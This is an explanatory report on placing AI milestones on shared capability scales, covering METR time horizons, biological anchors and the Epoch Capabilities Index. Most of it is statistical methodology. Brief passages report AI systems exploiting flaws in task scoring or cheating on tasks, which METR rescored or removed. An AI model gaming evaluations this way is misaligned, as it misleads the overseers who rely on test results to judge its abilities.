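# Placing AGI, automated coding and other AI milestones on one capability scale

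## Milestones, metrics and thresholds

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability, called milestones. Some milestones are narrow, such as automating all programming at an AI company. The broadest is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything a human mind can do. A common way to date a milestone is to pick a metric that rises as AI systems improve, decide what value the milestone requires, and extend the past trend to that value. The best-known such metric is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks,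 or standard sets of test tasks.

A shared scale is attractive because forecast dates are hard to compare. "AGI", "automated coding" and "full automation" name different events, and two forecasters who both write "AGI" may not mean the same one. Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast of the 1,714 asked about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the 774 asked about "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

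The respondents put machines beating people at every task and machines being able to take over every occupation some seventy years apart, although occupations consist of tasks and the two ought to happen at about the same time. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 had produced a similar gap. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or taken automation to mean that employers adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Those who got the occupations question had also just thought through four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question affected forecasts even for a single milestone. Researchers asked for the year by which machine intelligence would have a given probability of arriving put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for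 its probability by fixed years put it 34 years away.

The dates in that survey are now outdated. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The difficulty with names remains, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel study from June 2026, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record) expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2047. A headline could give either year as the date when AI matches professionals. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had the same problem when it charted how several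 forecasters had changed their minds about AGI. It put them all under one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour, and conceded that for some of them this was "a bit of a stretch".

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, mostly uses narrower terms instead of AGI. Much of the later debate about thresholds concerns these terms, so their exact definitions matter.

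The oldest of these milestones is the superhuman coder (SC), which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined for *AI 2027*. An SC can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 agents, each doing in a day what its best engineer does in 30. The definition covers programming experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

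The Automated Coder (AC) has since replaced the SC as the AI Futures Project's main coding milestone. It sets a lower bar, dropping the SC's requirements for thirtyfold speed and numbers. A leading AI company with an AC would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model treats this condition as met when AI systems working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, can get as much coding done as its human coders would without any AI. A company could reach this milestone and still keep every engineer, because people and AI together may do better than AI alone.

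A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development, making human researchers in the field obsolete. Besides coding ability, it needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the 2025 model, a SAR using 1% of the company's computing power must have as much research taste as a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. The earlier *AI 2027* forecasts also required those researchers to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were describing the SAR, like the AC, in terms of a company's preference. They placed it roughly at the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. SAR forecasts from April 2025 and November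 2026 therefore refer to different achievements.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. In the AI Futures Project's thought experiment for this milestone, a system placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not automate them all at once, but it must be able to take on any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its charts of past forecasts. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), "AGI" instead means AI that performs about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, who need not be a top expert.

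These definitions use different kinds of test, each with its own weakness. Measuring the share of tasks an AI can do requires someone to list the tasks and weight them. Davidson weights them by their economic value in 2020 and acknowledges that the list changes as the economy creates new tasks. A test based on a company's preference needs no list, because a manager weighing such a choice would consider everything the engineers do, including work that benchmarks leave out. But no company actually faces the choice, so an outsider has to infer the answer. Comparison with experts depends on which experts are chosen and on the AI's computing budget, so the AI Futures Project includes computing budgets in its definitions.

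Forecasts also differ in their conditions. Grace and colleagues asked about machine intelligence on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Lifland and colleagues then decided that its dates would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without such slowdowns.

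### The method and its assumptions

The method has three parts: a metric, which is the number that rises as AI systems improve; a threshold for each milestone, which is the score at which the forecaster takes the milestone to have arrived; and a growth curve for the metric. Together they fix the crossing date, when the extended trend reaches the threshold. If the metric doubles at a steady pace, the sum is short:

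crossing date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current score)

For example, in April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic measured progress by the 80% horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds four times in five. The best system's horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder (SC) was a month and a half of working time, about 250 hours. That is a thousand times the starting horizon, or about ten doublings, which would take 45 months and put the crossing date at the end of 2028. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, which is a little over sixteen doublings and moves the date to the spring of 2031.

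The growth curve can matter as much as the threshold. Both forecasters gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and they modelled it by cutting 10% from each successive doubling. On that curve Jurkovic's threshold falls in August 2027 and Lifland's in April 2028. Two thresholds eighty times apart now lie eight months apart, where steady doubling had put more than two years between them. (Their published model also adjusted for cost, for unreleased systems and for AI speeding up its own development, so its dates differ from this bare arithmetic.)

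Such a date is meaningful only if the metric tracks what the milestone requires. Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that a benchmark alone would do this. In their second method, they started with a benchmark of AI research tasks and listed what a system with top marks might still lack before it was an SC. It might fail in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, when nobody supplied tests to check its work, or when several projects depended on one another. If a system improves only at what the benchmark contains, its score can rise a lot without bringing it closer to the milestone.

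The milestone also has to correspond to a single threshold on the metric, so that any two systems with the same score either both qualify or both fall short. Forecasters relax this requirement by giving the threshold as a range, and the ranges are very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon of a superhuman coder ran from one month to 1,200 years. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

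Placing several milestones on one scale also assumes an order. Part of the order holds by definition, since the AI Futures Project counts a system as a SAR only if it is also an AC. Placing TED-AI after the SAR is an empirical claim, and the project calls its translation from AI research skill to general ability very rough. The researchers in the 2023 survey might not have accepted the order. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the answers fell most often into the category of computer and mathematical work, which is close to the work of the AC and the SAR, the first milestones in the order.

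Finally, the trend has to continue until it reaches the threshold. The AI Futures Project has a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's series began with systems from 2019, so in 2025 the rule supported extending the trend by about six years. The forecast also depends heavily on how the trend is assumed to bend along the way. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter of the AI Futures Model that governs whether doublings get faster could move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049.

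### The brain as an earlier yardstick

Forecasters worked in this way before anyone measured time horizons, with computing power as the metric. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was dating human-level AI from the processing speed of the brain in 1988. The most developed version is Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra measured training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and derived the threshold in steps. The central estimate for the brain was about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Cotra allowed a transformative model ten times as much. From that figure and the design of existing neural networks came a size of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The compute needed for training was then

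training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second of its own experience, P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of learning episodes that a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience in each episode, and is not the same thing as METR's time horizon. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years plausible for H, and the median threshold accordingly ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Other anchors included the computation in a human lifetime and in the whole of evolution. The weighted result, set against a forecast of when such training runs would become affordable, put the median date around 2050.

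Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the threshold and added a second milestone, AI able to perform only 20% of cognitive tasks. Both were measured in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the second milestone, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible. At the pace that human investment alone would sustain, about half an order of magnitude a year, crossing that gap would take eight years. When the model included partly capable AI speeding up research and attracting more spending, the median fell to three years. The median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Davidson gives for Cotra's framework.

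Both dates now look late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes this to faster growth in effective compute than Cotra and Davidson had expected. They had predicted about 3.6-fold growth a year, but it was about 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than they had assumed. With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was always estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this wrong. The range of Cotra's estimates gives the reply some support. The lowest and highest medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which would leave more than twelve years of uncertainty at the expected growth rate and still leave nearly seven at the actual one.

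Benchmark trends have largely replaced comparisons with the brain because forecasters can check them along the way. Every new AI system gets a score on METR's tasks, so forecasters can see within months whether the trend is holding. A comparison with the brain gives one distant number that no existing system can confirm or refute. The AI Futures Project therefore kept effective compute as the underlying scale but changed how it finds the threshold. It extends the time-horizon trend to the horizon it thinks an Automated Coder needs, and uses the effective compute at that point. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate this threshold, using company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers). They give uplift the most weight. The brain comparison, however doubtful, provided a threshold from outside the trend.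 With a benchmark, forecasters have to decide for themselves what score an Automated Coder would get.

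## How the task time horizon is measured

A time horizon combines how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks with how often an AI system succeeds at them. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They wanted to compare systems of very different strength on one scale. An ordinary benchmark stops separating systems once they all score near 100%, and percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Human working time can measure tasks ranging from picking a file to a week of programming.

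### Tasks, people and runs

METR's first suite contained 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds and cover single steps in a programmer's work, such as identifying the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each with a fixed length of eight hours. A one-minute task might be to look up a fact on Wikipedia. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speed-up of a tool that tests trading strategies. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

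To time the longer tasks, METR hired software, machine-learning and security professionals who averaged about five years' experience. They worked in the same environment as the AI systems, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these human attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without usable baselines, METR's researchers estimated the length.

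The AI system then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and, more recently, six. It works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and carries out its commands, and it has a limited budget of time and text. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark from human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also look for attempts that exploited a flaw in the scoring and rescore them where necessary.

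### The logistic fit

AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each system, METR describes this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that twenty versions of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

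The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8, then on a half-hour task ln h − ln t is ln 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.11, which corresponds to a 75% chance of success. On an eight-hour task, the chance is 25%. The 80% horizon is two hours × (1/4)^(1/0.8), or about 21 minutes. With a steeper slope of 1.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be 48 minutes. Among the systems Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

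METR gets the trend from a second fit, plotting the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and drawing a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days over that period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

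They obtained the interval by resampling task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeating the calculation on each sample. The horizons of individual systems are far less certain than the slope, because a sample with many easy tasks raises every system's horizon together, which moves the line up without changing its slope much. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a January 2026 note for METR about the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

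Failures on very short tasks can lengthen an AI system's measured 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on these tasks, but AI systems do sometimes fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Barry also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For recent systems, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

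Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by 5–10% for most systems, but it cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few RE-Bench tasks on which the system does very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry attributes the drop to the large effect a few tasks can have in a small suite.

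### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long a system can work unattended. When AI systems succeed at such tasks, they are usually several times faster than a person. The horizon also does not measure the total amount of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. It counts work as a long task only when the work has parts that depend on one another, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault.

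A system with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent draws from the fitted curve. Much of the uncertainty in a 50% horizon is therefore about which tasks a system can do, so retrying a failed task helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

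Kwa also warns against assuming that people can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or higher. Doubling the horizon does not necessarily halve the human labour, because the remaining failures may take longer to fix. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in the suite, which are mostly software tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

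### The task suites since 2025

The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the systems that appeared later in 2025. In January 2026 METR replaced it with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions confused people, the scoring contained errors or a system could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

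With the new tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because older systems scored lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Ten doublings would take about four and a half years at the slower rate and a little over three and a half at the faster one, so this revision alone could move the projected date for reaching a much longer horizon by almost a year. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to carry over its old scores for the three systems from before 2023. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would mean that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

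AI systems soon approached the limit of this suite too. When METR posted an early result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added harder tasks. Using new tasks whose answers a program can check, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that the longest horizons of public systems were up to 27 hours. The added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some are more open-ended and require judgment, where AI systems remain weaker.

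A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, roughly half the figure in the original paper. New tasks alone do not explain the difference, because METR had already found a doubling time of 109 days on its original suite for systems released from 2024 onwards. But the change to version 1.1 moved some individual horizons by more than half, so a 27-hour horizon on the November tasks is not exactly comparable with a 12-hour horizon on the earlier ones.

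### Errors in the human times

The logistic fit treats the length of every task as exactly known, although the times METR recorded varied widely from person to person. Familiarity with the work makes a large difference. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real problems from METR's own code and found that the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI systems succeeded on these problems about as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need only a few minutes.

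METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. On the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Many failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI system, such as boredom or an interruption, and METR's pay scheme gave contractors a reason to abandon a hard task and start another. But the slowest workers are the most likely to give up on a difficult task, so the successful attempts are faster than a full sample would be. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and understates the horizons of the systems that complete them.

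Random error in the task lengths has the opposite effect on the longest horizons, inflating them. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For the researchers' own estimates, the factor is four. The tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overstated, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones, so a system that completes them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, Barry added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to noise-free data. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40% under the standard logistic curve. Barry stresses that this is very uncertain, and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for leading systems.

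*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the doubling time. It allowed for failed attempts, tasks with very few baselines, and tasks that no human had completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failures raises horizons and Barry's noise correction lowers them by a similar amount, so it is hard to say whether METR's figures are too high or too low.

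A uniform error in task lengths doesn't change the doubling time, because the logistic formula depends only on the ratio of the horizon h to the task length t. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should, every task length would double and so would every horizon. The trend line would move up by one doubling and keep its slope. Even a 2.3-fold error would shift the line by only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

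An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had tended to give harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks are really longer than recorded and progress has been faster than it looks. Kwa reports a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR estimated the lengths of most long tasks without timing anyone, and so may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. On version 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. If METR's lengths were 50% too high for the longer tasks but right for the shorter ones, the later horizon would be about 213 minutes and the doubling time 4.9 months. The same error would barely change the doubling time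 over the full range since 2019, because the horizons span more than three orders of magnitude.

Both METR and ErnestScribbler estimate a doubling time by fitting a straight line. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped trends to the version 1.1 data and found that they fit past progress about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A robust doubling time therefore summarizes progress so far well, but is weaker evidence that progress will continue on the same trend.

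### Equal ratios and equal progress

On METR's chart, each doubling of the horizon takes up the same vertical distance. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that equal distances represent equal amounts of progress only on an interval scale, where one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. If the chart had such a scale, going from 3 minutes to 30 would be as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis doubts that any measure of AI capability has this property.

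Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the point on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In METR's formula, difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They let the data determine the shape instead:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. They estimated f with a spline, a flexible curve, which they constrained never to fall. A second version of their model drew on item-response theory, which test designers use to infer the difficulty of exam questions from people's answers. This version gave each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length could differ in difficulty. To compare the versions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the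 other four. Both of their models were more accurate than a straight-line version on all twelve measures they tried.

The conversion is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. AI systems therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Reading time may partly explain this, because long instructions slow a person down without necessarily making a task harder for an AI system. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

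A system's time horizon can leap across a flat stretch even when its ability grows steadily. In a hypothetical example, suppose ability grows by one point every four months, and difficulty normally rises by one point for each doubling of human time, but by only a quarter of a point per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. At the normal rate, the horizon would double every four months, so the nearly four doublings from 2 to 30 minutes would take about 16 months. In the flat stretch, they take about four months. If difficulty instead rose faster than usual as tasks got longer, the same steady growth would look like a slowdown.

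The correction mostly affects GPT-4-era systems, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their recalculated horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight-line and flexible fits are nearly the same, so there is no sign that the recent doublings required little gain in capability for this reason.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of time. Its steady rise would then reflect steady growth in ability at these tasks, even though the times on its axis are somewhat wrong in the middle of the range. Those errors would matter little to someone who only wants to know how fast AI is improving, but a forecaster who sets a threshold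 in hours still needs the conversion from ability to time to be right at that threshold.

A forecaster can calculate a crossing date as long as the horizon keeps doubling at a predictable rate, even if the doublings do not all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially so far. But if ability grows steadily, the horizon will stay on that trend only while each doubling of human time adds about the same amount of difficulty. The longest tasks in version 1.1 take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this relationship will hold for longer ones.

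## How composite capability indices are built

Measuring a time horizon requires knowing how long people take to do each task, and METR has mostly had to estimate this for the longest tasks. A composite capability index doesn't need these times. It estimates how difficult a test is from how well AI systems do on it, and how able a system is from the difficulty of the tests it does well on. Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) this way, currently from 41 benchmarks, using the statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025).

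### Abilities, difficulties and slopes

The model gives every AI system one number, its ability C. Every benchmark gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped curve that METR fits, with ability replacing the log of the horizon and difficulty replacing the log of the task length. A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability takes the score from near zero to near 100%. A benchmark with a shallow slope contains a wider mix of easy and hard questions, so it can distinguish systems over a wider range of ability.

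An invented example shows how the model compares systems that never took the same test. It uses an easy benchmark and a hard one, both with a slope of 1. The hard benchmark did not exist in 2022, and nobody ran the 2026 system on the easy one.

| System | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | none | 0 |
| 2024 | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 2026 | none | 50% | 4.4 |

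We can set the easy benchmark's difficulty at zero. The 2022 system scored 50% on it, so its ability is also zero. The 2024 system scored 90%, which on this curve puts it 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so its ability is 2.2. It scored 10% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 2.2 units below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 4.4. The 2026 system scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 4.4. The model also predicts the missing scores, about 1% for the 2022 system on the hard benchmark and about 99% for the 2026 system on the easy one.

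The 2024 system is the only link in this comparison, and the result also depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, a score of 10% would put the 2024 system only 1.1 units below the benchmark, and the 2026 system would come out at 3.3 instead of 4.4. Estimating the slope, which is how quickly scores on the hard benchmark rise with ability, requires at least two overlapping systems of different ability.

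Real data need much more overlap because scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues excluded any system with results on three or fewer benchmarks, leaving 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They then fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost every system scores near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think the fit overstates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

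The model resembles item-response theory, but it uses a benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions, which are often unavailable. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its influence on the index, though the questions and answers would be the same.

### How the units are fixed

The formula depends only on the slope multiplied by the gap between ability and difficulty. Predicted scores therefore stay the same if every ability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65. The best systems gained about 0.55 units a year,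 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The paper lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 and 1.97, so one unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points. The zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than 130.

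A system's score can change even if the system doesn't, because Epoch fits all the data together and each new result can shift existing scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 166 by late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, two points equal about seven weeks of progress, so a threshold in ECI points is precise only for a particular version of the index. Epoch has also changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version that has better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between systems.

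### Converting the index into a time horizon

An ability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues looked for a conversion into METR's time horizon. They took the systems that had both an ability score and a measured horizon, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For OpenAI's o3, which has an ability of 2.51, the formula gives a time horizon of 108 minutes, close to the 110 minutes METR measured. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon doubles with each gain of 0.19 units in ability, or about five ECI points, which agrees with the rule of thumb Epoch gave when it launched the index. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

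Ho and colleagues tested the line on the remaining 40% of systems and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Single benchmarks usually did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 of 38 that had enough systems in common with METR's data for a comparison. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but on only about ten systems. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, predicted worse than guessing the average would have, even though METR's tasks are mostly software tasks.

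The regression covers a limited range, since by late 2025 METR had measured horizons of a few hours at most. The thresholds that forecasters propose for automated coding run from weeks to many years. Ho and colleagues still extended their trend to an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, for which the formula gives a horizon of roughly 1,900 hours, close to a year of full-time work. They report the result as 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, which fits the formula only if a week has 168 hours and the unrounded ability was nearer 4.5. Reading the figure as 17 working weeks would understate the horizon by about two doublings.

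So far the conversion has held up reasonably well beyond its original range. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's comparison, 16 points above GPT-5. At five points per doubling, that implies a horizon of about 21 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. The match is only approximate, since they used new tasks and may have tested newer systems.

Agreement between ECI and METR's published horizons is also weaker evidence about human time than it appears, because Nguyen and Fithian found that the horizons track ability better than time. Ability and time diverge between 2 and 30 minutes. That range runs from Claude 2 to o1-mini on the regression formula, more than half of the distance from Claude 2 to GPT-5. The straight line therefore shows that ECI and METR's tasks rank and space AI systems in much the same way, but not that five points always double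 the length of work, in hours, that a system can do.

METR now has its own index, called MCI. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues includes it alongside the time horizon and uses a separate modelling method for it. An index could be useful to METR because it can place a task on a scale by how AI systems perform on it, even when there is no reliable measure of how long the task takes people.

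### Effective compute and the index

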